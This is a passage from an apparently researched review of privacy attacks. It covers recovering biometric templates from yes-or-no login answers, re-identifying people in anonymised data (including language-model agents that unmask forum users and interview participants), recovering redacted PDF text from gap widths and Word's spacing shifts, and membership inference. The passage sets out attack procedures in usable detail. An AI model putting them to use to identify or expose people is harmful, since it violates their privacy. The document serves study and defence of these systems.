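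They also proposed a replacement, Snapper-FE, which rounds the template to the grid and stores only hashes of the result. PIPE did no better against it than random guessing. In tests on photographs of celebrities, Snapper-FE accepted 83.5% of genuine pairs and 4.0% of strangers, compared with 91.1% and 0.6% for unprotected templates.

Snapper-FE comes with a proof that covers every attack, provided that faces are unpredictable enough. The scheme splits each template into 21 blocks. With the settings that Prabhakar and colleagues used, their bound is informative only if each block has about 39 bits of unpredictability to someone who already knows all the earlier blocks. That looks hard to satisfy, because 33 bits are enough to give everyone alive a different number. A few known blocks might well identify the person, and the later blocks would then be unpredictable mainly because photographs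 of the same person vary. Prabhakar and colleagues say that measuring the true unpredictability of faces is beyond the scope of their work. Snapper-FE's resistance to PIPE is therefore better established than its resistance to all attacks.

*From Classification to Consistent Templates* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) makes a similar claim on less evidence. The researchers train several classifiers to recognise the same enrolled people, but give each classifier its own shuffled list of labels. A person's template is the series of labels the classifiers assign them, and the system stores a hash of it. With 100 people and 12 classifiers, there are 100¹², or 10²⁴, possible series. The researchers made a billion random guesses, and none succeeded.

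But an attacker would not have to guess uniformly. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker has the trained classifiers but not the tables of shuffled labels. Classifiers that recognise the same people should usually identify the same person in a photograph. An attacker might therefore learn which labels refer to the same person by running many real or artificial faces through all twelve classifiers, and would then need to test closer to 100 candidates than 10²⁴. Song and colleagues treat weaknesses in the classifiers as a separate problem and did not test this attack.

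### Encrypted matching and the stolen key

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so it can measure how close a new template is to a stored one without being able to read either. The claim that a thief can't read the stored templates then depends on the key staying secret and on a proof that breaking the encryption is at least as hard as solving certain well-studied mathematical problems.

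Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested attacks in which the thief has the key as well as the encrypted templates. They decrypted the templates and trained a network to reconstruct faces from them. For ArcFace templates of the LFW photographs, 95.9% of the reconstructed faces matched at a false match rate of 0.1%. This is unsurprising, since anyone with the key can recover the original templates. They also attacked two transforms, BioHashing and MLP-Hash, assuming that the keys had leaked, and succeeded 92.7% and 77.5% of the time, respectively.

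*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) studies designs in which the key stays with the sensor that takes the new photograph, so an intruder on the matching server can't decrypt anything. Early versions returned a similarity score. Researchers already knew how to recover a template from scores, and Rahimi and colleagues did it with 513 attempts. Newer systems return only yes or no, which is the least a system can reveal and still authenticate people.

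### Recovering a template from yes and no

An attacker who can submit any list of numbers as a template, and try often enough, can recover the stored template from yes-or-no answers alone. A template of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. The system accepts every point within a certain distance of the stored template, so the accepted points fill a sphere centred on it. The attacker doesn't know where the centre is but can test whether any point is inside the sphere.

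The attacker first submits templates of strangers' faces until the system accepts one, which takes 1/FMR attempts on average. The accepted template is a point inside the sphere. From there, the attacker moves in a random direction, far enough to be certain of being outside. The surface lies somewhere between the two points. The attacker submits the midpoint, learns which half contains the surface, and repeats this on that half. After 20 steps, the interval is about a millionth of its original length.

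Each repetition, in a new random direction, gives another point on the surface. In two dimensions, three points on a circle determine its centre, and in d dimensions it takes d + 1 points. If f is the stored template and r the radius, every surface point q satisfies |f − q|² = r². Subtracting the equation for one point from that for another leaves

2f · (q₁ − q₂) = |q₁|² − |q₂|²

The radius and the square of f cancel, leaving a linear equation in f. With 513 surface points, the attacker gets 512 such equations for the 512 entries of f, and a computer solves them at once.

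If P is the number of halving steps for each point, the expected number of attempts is

1/FMR + P(d + 1)

With P = 20 and d = 512, the second term is 20 × 513 = 10,260. Finding the first accepted face adds 100 attempts at an FMR of 1% or 1,000 at an FMR of 0.1%, for totals of 10,360 and 11,260. Withholding scores makes the attacker do about 20 times as much work as when the system returns them.

Rahimi and colleagues tried this on 300 people from LFW, with templates from the recognition models ArcFace and FaceNet. The recovered templates were almost identical to the originals. They then searched a face generator for matching images. In the easiest scenario, 99% to 100% of the rebuilt faces passed. In the hardest scenario, which used a different photograph and a different model, faces from ArcFace templates passed 80% of the time at a false match rate of 1% and 55% of the time at 0.1%. For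 FaceNet templates, the figures were 65% and 33.6%.

The attack gets its information from the answers that a login system has to give, and it leaves the encryption intact. Rahimi and colleagues expect the same result for any protection that preserves recognition accuracy, but they tested only this kind of system and did not run the encrypted yes-or-no decision from end to end. Their computing time of under two seconds excludes a real server's response time.

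### Limiting attempts and raw templates

An operator can slow this attack by limiting attempts. Making 10,360 attempts takes less than three hours at one a second, but nearly three years at ten a day. The limit has to count all attempts, though. Many systems lock an account only after several failures in a row, which should stop the attacker during the first stage, before the system has accepted any face. An attacker who gets past that stage has a template that the system always accepts, and can submit it every few tries to reset the counter.

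An attacker who only wants to get into the account can stop at the first acceptance, after about 100 or 1,000 attempts. The other 10,260 attempts are needed only to recover the template, and with it a face that may also work elsewhere.

The other reply is that an attacker standing in front of a camera can't submit a list of numbers. The halving steps need exact points in template space, and most of those points don't correspond to any photograph. Rahimi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the sensor or can otherwise send templates straight to the matching server, which they note is a common assumption in the field. Whether it is realistic depends on the system. A guarded border gate may keep outsiders away from the connection between camera and server. An app that computes templates on the customer's own phone gives an attacker more opportunity to tamper with what it sends, unless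 the server can verify that each template came from a genuine camera. Rahimi and colleagues leave open whether a combination of such defences would stop the attack.

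## Re-identifying people in anonymised data

Re-identification means linking a record or text without a name to the right person. Attackers mostly do it by comparing two sources, so they usually have nothing to decrypt or invert. They look for a few harmless details in the record that together fit only one person, then find the same details in a source that gives names. Suppose a hospital releases records with each patient's sex, date of birth and ZIP code. If a voter register lists only one woman with a certain date of birth in a ZIP code, the attacker knows which record is hers. Privacy researchers call such details quasi-identifiers and the comparison a linkage attack.

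### Three classic results

Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code single out 87% of people in the United States. So few details are enough because there are about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date for people under 80 (2 × 365 × 80). If 8,000 people live in a ZIP code and their birth dates fall evenly, about 87% of them share their combination with nobody else there. This rough estimate matches Sweeney's figure partly by luck, since ZIP codes vary widely in population. Philippe Golle found only 63% using data from the 2000 census, as the Swiss lawyers Husi-Stämpfli and Gubser (2026) note in *Zwischen Schutz und Scheinanonymität*.

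Netflix once published its customers' film ratings without their names for a contest. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of these customers to public profiles on IMDb, a film website, using a handful of films for each. Their method gives most weight to rare choices. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, describe a version that scores two profiles as

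Σ 1/log(nᵢ)

The sum runs over the items that both profiles share, and nᵢ is the number of people who have item i. A film that 100,000 people rated adds 0.09 to the score, while one that 20 people rated adds 0.33. The attacker accepts the best match only if its score is high enough.

In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four pairs of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

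### Unique records and identified people

Sweeney and de Montjoye measured how many people are unique. To name one of those people, an attacker also needs a second source that includes them, gives their name and records the same details without errors. Real attacks can therefore succeed much less often than uniqueness rates suggest.

*Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) describes a test in which six people tried to identify those involved in ten German court verdicts. Evert's team chose verdicts with many revealing details and allowed up to 35 minutes for each. The attackers identified an insurance company from the format of a case reference and a city from its rent index, but no natural persons. They also made many false matches, including one with press reports of a similar accident whose date differed by exactly one month. Ten verdicts are too few to establish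 that the risk is low. If attackers could identify someone in one in four such verdicts, they would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time.

In July 2026 the European Commission told Google's parent company, Alphabet, how to anonymise the search data it must share with competing search engines. Alphabet has to remove user identifiers and exact times, and delete searches containing names, addresses or other terms that fewer than 50 signed-in users have searched for. At least 1,000 users must share each combination of language, location and device type. In *Anonymous in Name Only*, Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) examined 4.87 billion Irish searches from a six-month period after this treatment. (This figure comes from their table; their text has "million" instead of "billion".) About 18% of the queries occurred only once. When they also compared language, location, device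 and day, 44% of the records were unique.

The researchers report re-identifying dozens of people in the Irish and Spanish data using simple text searches, such as looking for people who had typed their own full names or asked for directions from home. Many rare names stayed in the data because the software failed to recognise them as names and then approved each word separately. Dozens is a tiny number next to two billion unique records, but the researchers did not try to identify everyone they could, so the real number at risk must be higher. However, a unique search often contains nothing about the person who typed it, so 44% is a poor estimate of how many people an attacker could name.

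### An agent with a search engine

Linkage used to require either tables with matching columns or hours of skilled investigation. Lermen and colleagues showed in February 2026 that language models can do this investigation using ordinary text. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and personal websites. The researchers then gave each summary to an agent, a language model that can search the web and decide what to look up next, and told it to identify the person.

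The agent named the right person 226 times and the wrong person 25 times, and nearly always abstained in the remaining cases. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90% (226 of 251). Its recall, the share of findable targets it correctly identified, was 67% (226 of 338). An attacker can usually raise precision by answering only when confident, but this lowers recall. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

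Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link their account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and probably write more freely about their work and lives than people who are. The agent did less well on other groups, identifying 13 of 25 academics on Reddit (72% precision) and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice there (90% precision).

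The researchers built a second attack that doesn't use the open web, so that they could measure what each part contributes. It looks for a known person's account in a fixed pool of candidates, in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads each person's posts or profile and writes a summary of the details that could identify them.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each summary into an embedding, and the program picks the 100 candidates whose embeddings are most similar to the target's.
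3. **Reason.** A language model chooses the likeliest of the 100 or rejects them all, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the attacker discards matches that score below a threshold.

The team tested this by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99% precision, an adapted version of the Netflix method reached a recall of 0.1%. Extracting and searching raised recall to 4.4%, and the full attack raised it to 45.1%. Part of the gain came from the language model's ability to use anything a user had mentioned, while the Netflix method compared 332 fixed attributes, such as employers and programming languages.

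The 45.1% figure would shift considerably with a few more or fewer errors, because it corresponds to 445 correct matches and, at 99% precision, only about four wrong ones. Lermen and colleagues give 33.0% elsewhere for what appears to be the same test. They also knew the right answers, so they could find the threshold that gave 99% precision. A real attacker would have to estimate it. Both figures are still hundreds of times higher than the older method's result.

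People who have written more are much easier to re-identify. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they correctly matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### When few targets have a match

In the LinkedIn test, every target had an account in the pool. A real attacker may be looking for people who have no account there at all, and every name the attack gives for such a person is wrong. Let π be the share of targets who have a match. Let r be the recall, w the share of findable targets for whom the attack names the wrong person, and f the share of the others for whom it names anyone. Then

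precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 targets, r is 60%, and w and f are both 2%. The attack stays the same in every row of this table, and only the share of findable targets changes:

| Targets with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,000 | 200 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 200 | 3% |

A precision figure from a test in which everyone has a match therefore doesn't carry over to a search in which few people do. Lermen and colleagues expect real attackers to make no more wrong guesses than theirs did, even if recall is lower. But with the same number of wrong guesses, lower recall means lower precision. If the Hacker News agent had made the same 25 errors but named only 25 people correctly, its precision would have been 50%.

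They also report that their attack can keep a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 has a match. Among ten million targets, 1,000 would then have a match and the attack would find 90 of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could name only ten people wrongly, or one in a million. The researchers had only about 5,000 targets without a match. Even if the attack named nobody in all 5,000 cases, the true rate of wrong names could be as high as about 6 in 10,000, which would produce some 6,000 wrong names beside the 90 right ones. The attack may well be as precise as they say, but the test was far too small to confirm it.

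### Interviews with unknown participants

In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after redacting some details. An AI interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent research project. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and an agent to search for the publications. The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li accepted six after comparing the interviews with the publications by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the six were dissertations, which have a single author, but a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to one of them.

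Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews. Their agent named 11 people. They rejected two of these matches because the interview contradicted the person's academic profile, which left nine.

Neither team can fully verify its results, because Anthropic has not published who took part. The researchers could only judge whether a publication or a career fitted the interview. A fit is good evidence when many unusual details match, but two people in the same small field may fit equally well. The success rates also depend on which interviews the teams chose to attack. One team matched six of 24 interviews (25%) and the other nine of 33 (27%), but out of all 125 scientists the figures are about 5% and 7%.

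*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026) reported a search of all 1,250 interviews. Wen and Li kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 people, or 3.4%. Repeating the search filters out random errors, but a model can also make the same mistake every time.

To test the models against known answers, the researchers generated 822 artificial interviews from public web pages about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The best models identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models identified 15% to 28% from their training alone, without searching the web. When the six strongest setups reported high confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could discard most false matches without checking them. The risk varied widely by occupation. On average, the models confidently identified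 51% of professors, whose work is easy to find online, but only 6% of actors.

Wen and Li caution against treating these rates as estimates for the general population. Everyone in the test had a public web page, and the researchers wrote each interview from details on such pages. The results are more useful for comparing attacks and defences. For example, on a sample of interviews that at least one setup had already identified, masking names and places lowered the average success rate only from 75% to 62%.

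Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". On that account, it had never claimed that participants couldn't be identified. But Li points out that the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them, which they could easily have taken as a promise of anonymity.

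### Swiss court rulings

An earlier study, *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), tested whether several language models could identify people in 7,673 anonymised rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The court checked the models' plausible guesses, and the models had identified only one person. The researchers concluded that the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases and hoped this would encourage courts to publish more rulings.

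The models could not search the web, though. Nyffenegger and colleagues tested GPT-4, the most capable model, on only the 50 rulings where other models had made the most reasonable guesses, and it kept answering that the person's name was not in the text. They suspect that OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy. If so, its results reflect that training as well as its ability to identify people.

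A smaller test in the same study gave a very different result. The researchers had used newspaper reports to work out by hand who seven rulings were about. Without the articles, no model identified any of the seven people. GPT-4 identified five when a program gave it each ruling along with relevant passages picked from a collection of articles, although it gave the full name in only one case. The researchers had put together the collection themselves, knowing that it contained the answers. Finding the right articles was the hard part, and the agents in the 2026 studies do this kind of searching on their own.

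Nyffenegger and colleagues urged courts to repeat such checks regularly before publishing, but nobody appears to have published a retest of the Swiss rulings with newer models. In August 2025, *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* still cited the study for the finding that current risks were low. The study is good evidence about models from 2023 working from memory, but very weak evidence about an agent that can read Swiss newspapers online.

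### What the law counts as anonymous

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous data, so organisations have a strong reason to claim that theirs is anonymous. Recital 26 requires them to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, including singling them out, and to take account of cost, time, available technology and technological developments.

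Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends imagining a motivated intruder who wants to identify someone in the data but starts with no knowledge of the people in it. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may ask people for information, but has no specialist skills such as hacking and doesn't break the law. Language models have made such a person far more capable. Li also tried the attack on the scientists' interviews by typing requests into ordinary chatbots with web search, without writing any code, and found it similarly successful.

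In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB on whether data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from shareholders and creditors, with code numbers in place of names, and had kept the key linking the numbers to the names. As Husi-Stämpfli and Gubser summarise the judgment, such data is not personal data for a recipient who cannot undo the coding. Under this relative approach, anyone who claims that data is anonymous has to specify who holds it. If someone steals the coded comments and can recognise the writers from what they wrote, the data is not anonymous for the thief, even if it was for Deloitte.

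On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft adopts the relative approach and would replace an opinion from 2014, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation closed on 30 October. Sánchez and colleagues list three criteria in the draft. The data should contain no combination of details unique to one person, or at least none that an attacker could match to that person. Nobody should be able to link two records of the same person, and nobody should be able to draw specific, meaningful inferences from the data.

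Nine days later, the Commission set out its rules for Google's search data. Sánchez and colleagues argue that the data fails all three criteria. Alphabet had proposed a stricter rule, k-anonymity, which requires at least k records to look alike, with k set at 30 for the query and 5 for the whole record. Unlike differential privacy, which adds random noise to give a mathematical guarantee, k-anonymity works only if someone correctly lists the details an attacker might know. The Commission rejected the proposal because it would have removed too much useful data. It reasoned that an attacker is unlikely to know the exact text of someone's search beforehand, and that Alphabet's tests had found re-identifications but not on a large scale.

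Sánchez and colleagues reply that the law requires anonymisation of all personal data, so no one should be identifiable. That is stricter than the wording of Recital 26, which counts only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Alphabet, which had lost the argument over its own proposal, also supplied the data for their study. But their examples are hard to dismiss on either ground. The person had typed their own name into the query, so the attacker didn't need to know the query beforehand and could use a simple text search, which is about as likely a means as any. The Commission also relies on contracts that forbid search companies to re-identify users. These may deter the companies but won't bind anyone who steals the data from them.

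### Claims that expire

Anonymised data can become identifiable as more outside information becomes available, and this may happen to one of the scientists' interviews. It was the seventh case in which Li's agent reported very high confidence, but Li rejected the match because the project was probably still under review at a journal. The agent had found earlier papers by a similar group of authors. Once the journal publishes the paper, anyone who repeats the search may be able to identify the interviewee.

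Attacks also improve. Wen and Li ran old and new models on the same 143 artificial interviews with the same search tool. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The gap overstates the progress in those 15 months, because GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model and Wen and Li had chosen interviews in which at least one setup could identify the person. Two of the five best setups used models whose weights anyone can download, so an organisation can't rely on AI companies to make their models refuse to identify people.

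Husi-Stämpfli and Gubser conclude that the effort needed for re-identification is not fixed, and that whoever holds the data must keep reassessing it. Under the relative approach, a file that is anonymous in a company's hands could become personal data when a new model comes out. A claim should therefore give the date of the test and the tools the testers used. A hospital that shares records under contract can repeat the test each year and stop sharing if the result is bad. It loses that option once the records are on the open web.

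## Recovering redacted text

The Irish search data exposed people because software had failed to recognise their names. Redaction can also fail after someone has found and blacked out the right words. The characters may still be in the file, the layout may narrow down what they were, or the surrounding sentences may reveal them. A tester should check in that order, because looking for leftover characters takes seconds, while no one can list everything a well-informed reader might guess.

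### Text left under the box

When a PDF stores text as characters, a black rectangle drawn over a line hides it on the screen, but readers can still select and copy the characters underneath. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, tested 11 popular redaction tools and found that two, PDFescape Online and PDFzorro, left the text in place. They also searched about ten million US court documents and found 6,541 names that anyone could copy from under black boxes.

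In December 2025, the US Justice Department began publishing its files on the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and people on Reddit and TikTok showed that they could copy blacked-out passages. In *A case study in PDF forensics*, written for the PDF Association, an industry body, Wyatt (2025) found that the department had correctly redacted the files he sampled from the main release of 19 December, which contained 4,085 PDFs. It had turned each page into an image and blackened the pixels themselves, so there were no characters left to copy. A picture that ran with a Guardian story about recoverable text came from one of these files.

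The text that people copied was in older court papers. Cohen, in *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case*, traced the error to a document the Virgin Islands attorney general's office filed in 2021. The Justice Department had reposted the whole case docket, including the faulty redactions. Wyatt found the same fault in an exhibit from a lawsuit against the bank JPMorgan. Five days after he published this correction, Kaur (2025), in *‘Redact’ resurfaces with the Epstein files*, still reported that copying and pasting could undo redactions in the records without specifying which ones.

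Wyatt overstates his evidence when he says the department correctly redacted all the PDFs in the December release, because he checked only a small random sample for hidden text. If he had checked 100 files and found no faults, about 3% of the release, or some 120 files, could still have been faulty.

A much larger release of about 3 million pages in early 2026 failed in other ways. In NeoSmart's *Recreating uncensored Epstein PDFs from raw encoded attachments*, the software developer Mahmoud Al-Qudsi described a partly redacted email followed by 76 pages of apparent gibberish. These pages were an attached PDF in the encoding that mail programs use to send files as text, so a reviewer searching them for names would have found none. NeoSmart's *EFTA00400459 has been cracked, DBC12.pdf liberated* reports that Al-Qudsi rebuilt the attachment, an invitation to a benefit, within days. His main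 difficulty was telling the digit 1 from the letter l in poor page images, and a second copy of the email elsewhere in the release helped him correct his mistakes.

The department also left many victims' names visible, according to WYSU's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs*. Sometimes a first name appeared in one document and the last name in another. Kaur describes a document with President Trump's name covered in one version but not in another. A tester who checks pages one at a time will miss these failures. Senators asked for an independent assessment of the redactions. In a letter of 23 April, the department's inspector general announced an audit of the department's compliance with the law that required the release (DOJ OIG, 2026).

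PDFs can also contain information that ordinary viewers don't show. Software often saves changes by adding them to the end of the file, which leaves the earlier version in place. In the December files, Wyatt found a hidden record that named the software the department had used. The record was harmless, but a document's earlier text could survive in the same way. The two programs he used to inspect the files also reported different values for basic facts such as the PDF version, so checking a file with only one program is not enough.

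### The width of the gap

Most redaction tools delete the characters but leave a gap of the same width so that the rest of the line stays where it was. In most typefaces letters have different widths, so the width of the gap rules out many words. In Times New Roman, *martian*, *templar* and *mineral* are equally wide, but *cat* is too narrow to fill the same gap.

PDFs made with Microsoft Word can leak more about a redacted name. Word's internal letter widths differ slightly from the font's. The error builds up along the line, and Word corrects it with tiny shifts, in units of 1/6,000 of an inch for 12-point type. The positions of the letters after a name therefore depend on the letters in the name. Several redaction tools delete the name but keep the shifts.

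Suppose an attacker knows that a redacted surname belongs to one of a company's 1,000 employees, who all have different surnames. The gap is 9.4 millimetres wide, in 12-point Times New Roman. The font divides the type size into 2,048 units and gives the letters of Jones widths of 797, 1,024, 1,024, 909 and 797. These add up to 4,551 units, so the name's width in points (1/72 of an inch) is

12 × 4,551 / 2,048 ≈ 26.7

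or 9.4 millimetres. Jones fits. Clark also comes to 4,551 units and fits equally well. Smith would take up 10.1 millimetres, so the attacker can rule it out.

Bland and colleagues measured how much such checks reveal, in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so a leak of b bits divides it by 2^b. Applied to the 1,000 employees, their averages for surnames give roughly these results:

| What the attacker can measure | Bits leaked | Wrong names that still fit |
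|---|---|---|
| Number of letters (Courier) | 2.9 | 134 |
| Exact width (Times New Roman) | 8.2 | 3 or 4 |
| Exact width and Word's shifts (Times New Roman) | 12.4 | 0.2 |

More names will fit in practice, because some widths are much more common than others. But an attacker who can measure the shifts will usually be left with one name, while a blind guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right.

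If the attacker knows nothing about the person, the list is much longer, but some surnames are more likely than others. Bland and colleagues simulated redactions of American surnames and guessed the most common surname that fit. They were right 28% of the time using the width alone, and 59% when they also used the shifts that Word versions 2007 to 2016 introduce. With the shifts, they were right 81% of the time for Calibri, whose letters vary more in width. Always guessing Smith would be right about 1% of the time.

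Redacted text was harder to recover from real documents. The researchers mostly shortened the list of candidates, though they state that they "effectively uncovered" hundreds of real redactions. They tried about 7 million possible names on 769 redactions in government reports and files released under freedom of information law. Only three redactions had a single match, and 421 had none. The median number of matches was 494 in one collection and 1,081 in the other.

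Some of these lists probably did not contain the right name. Among the court names that anyone could copy out, 72% were in a form that the researchers' dictionary did not cover, such as a first name followed by a last name. If the same were true of the 769 redactions, about 72% should have had no match, but only 55% had none. The other 17% would then have matched only wrong names, and they make up more than a third of the redactions with any match. Bland and colleagues therefore advise using the method to rule names out. The method is most dangerous when the attacker already has a short and complete list, such as the members of Congress.

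Turning the page into an image destroys most of the shifts but preserves the approximate width of the redacted text. In a test with 235,560 names, exact measurements distinguished 2,017 widths on average, and measurements from an image at 300 dots per inch still distinguished 252. Wyatt points out that some of the Epstein documents use Courier, in which every character has the same width, so even a properly applied black box reveals how many characters it covers.

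### Blurred and pixelated text

Pixelation divides part of an image into squares and replaces each square with its average colour, as *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) explains. The result looks unreadable, but it depends predictably on the original text, much as a hash depends on the phone number it was computed from. An attacker can draw a candidate word in the same font, pixelate it the same way and compare the squares. The same approach works for blurring.

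If a surname takes up 200 by 24 pixels and each square is 8 pixels wide, pixelation reduces 4,800 pixels to 75 averages. With 256 shades of grey, these averages could carry up to 600 bits, while picking one surname out of 151,671 takes about 17. Neighbouring squares resemble each other, so the true amount is lower, but still well above 17 bits.

Pixelation is weaker than hashing in one respect. A guess with one wrong letter still produces mostly correct squares, whereas changing one digit of a phone number changes its whole hash. The attacker can therefore work out a word piece by piece without having the whole word on a list. Bland and colleagues cite earlier work in which Hill and others used a statistical model to recover both pixelated and blurred text. The attacker must reproduce the font, size and position of the squares fairly closely, and larger squares leak less. A solid black box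 is no harder to apply and leaks nothing about the shapes of the letters.

### Filling the gap from context

An attacker may be able to infer the missing words from the rest of the document, even if the file contains no trace of them. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, automated this. Their program searches a collection of background documents for passages that seem relevant to a gap, and a language model then uses those passages and the surrounding text to fill it. They report recovering as many as 80% of the masked passages, but that figure depends on what the attacker already has. The table shows how often their smaller model restored the exact words:

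| Attacker's background documents | Wikipedia biographies | European court rulings | Names and other direct identifiers in the rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| General material | 7.6% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Also the originals of other texts | 9.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Also the original of this text | 80.1% | 66.0% | 28.6% |

The 80% figure comes from a test in which the collection included the unredacted original. An attacker who has the original has little need to infer the redacted text, although the Epstein files show that a publisher can release two versions of a document with different redactions. The general material for the court rulings also favored the attacker, because it included three computer-generated articles about each test case.

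A correct answer may be a lucky guess. The researchers also tested the models on notes about invented patients, whom no model could have read about, and the smaller model restored 18.3% of the masked details without any background documents. It must have relied on the rest of the note or on what such notes usually contain. To estimate how many correct answers are lucky guesses, a tester can score the model's answers against other patients' records. A model that always fills in "Boston" will be right about some of those patients too.

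Charpentier and Lison also had a program rank the 127 people the court rulings might concern. Picking ten at random would include the right person 7.9% of the time. The program's top ten included the right person 28.3% of the time when it was given the rulings with the gaps still in them, and 31.5% after the smaller model had filled the gaps using general material. Nearly all the risk came from the text the redactors had left visible.

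In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026), a Claude model tried to restore redacted text and got fewer than 10% of the missing tokens (words or parts of words) exactly right, which the paper presents as a sign of safety. But the correct tokens could all be common words, or they could include every patient's diagnosis. Exact matching also misses cases where an attacker learns the same fact in different words.

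Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, avoided that problem by scoring meaning. They split each medical record into separate facts and gave the attacker three of them, reworded, to find the matching record in the sanitised collection. A language model then judged how much of the original information that record still contained. The researchers report that a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal details left 74% of the information exposed.

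On the same measure, unsanitised records scored 85% rather than 100%, because the attacker sometimes picked the wrong record and the scoring was imperfect. Artificial records made with differential privacy scored about 10%, which roughly indicates how much unrelated text would seem to reveal. The tool therefore removed some information, and much of what remained was medical detail that it was never meant to remove. The records came from exam questions about imaginary patients, which probably contained few names to begin with. The share of records that the attacker found is easier to interpret, and sanitising lowered it only from 92% to 79%, so someone who knew three facts about a patient could usually still find the rest of the record.

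### What a correct procedure can prevent

The safest procedure Bland and colleagues describe, which comes from the US National Security Agency, is to replace the sensitive words in the original document with meaningless text, such as "REDACTED", before making the PDF. No sensitive characters remain to copy, and neither the width of the gap nor the position of any letter depends on the removed words. Courts and agencies may not be allowed to change a document's layout this way, but they can black out the whole line instead, which makes the attacker guess many more words.

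No treatment of a file can protect a name left visible in another copy, or a nickname the reviewers didn't know. Preventing inference from context means removing or rewriting the context too, so readers lose much of the document. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) asked language models to redact 514 emails and essays according to written security policies. Masking individual words removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts. The most thorough rewriting removed 80.9%, but kept only 37.6% of the harmless facts. When the researchers removed the evidence for a fact, the model that judged the results wrongly reported it as still inferable in only 2.6% of cases, so lucky guessing can't explain much of this leakage.

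Reviewers also have to agree on which context is sensitive. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of 85 people with its own labels. Participants agreed with 89.4% of the redactions labeled mandatory, but with only 47.7% of those that depended on context. An office can therefore follow its redaction rules and still publish details that about half its readers would have removed.

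## Testing whether a record was in a model's training data

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It can reveal private information about someone even if an attacker can't extract any of their record from the model. Suppose a cancer clinic trains a model on its patients' blood tests. Bob's results look unremarkable, but an attacker who has a copy and can show that the clinic trained on them learns that Bob was a patient there. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that reliably identifying even a few people in a sensitive medical dataset violates their privacy.

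People also use the same technique to audit models. A novelist may want to know whether a developer trained on her book, and the makers of a benchmark may want to know whether a model saw the questions beforehand. Developers use it to look for leaks because, as *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) points out, an attacker can do better than guessing only if the model encodes something about the record. Researchers also use it to test whether a model has unlearned a record.

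### Comparing a model with others like it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to each token that came next. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the simplest attack classifies a record as training data if its loss is below some threshold. But the loss mostly measures how predictable the text is, so a nursery rhyme has a low loss in almost any model, and a list of serial numbers may have a high loss even in a model that was trained on it.

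Carlini and colleagues correct for this by training other models, called reference models, in the same way as the target. Their likelihood-ratio attack has three steps:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, some with the record and some without it.
2. Compute each reference model's loss on the record, and fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the rest.
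3. Compute the target model's loss on the record and compare how likely that loss is under each curve.

The attacker's score is the ratio

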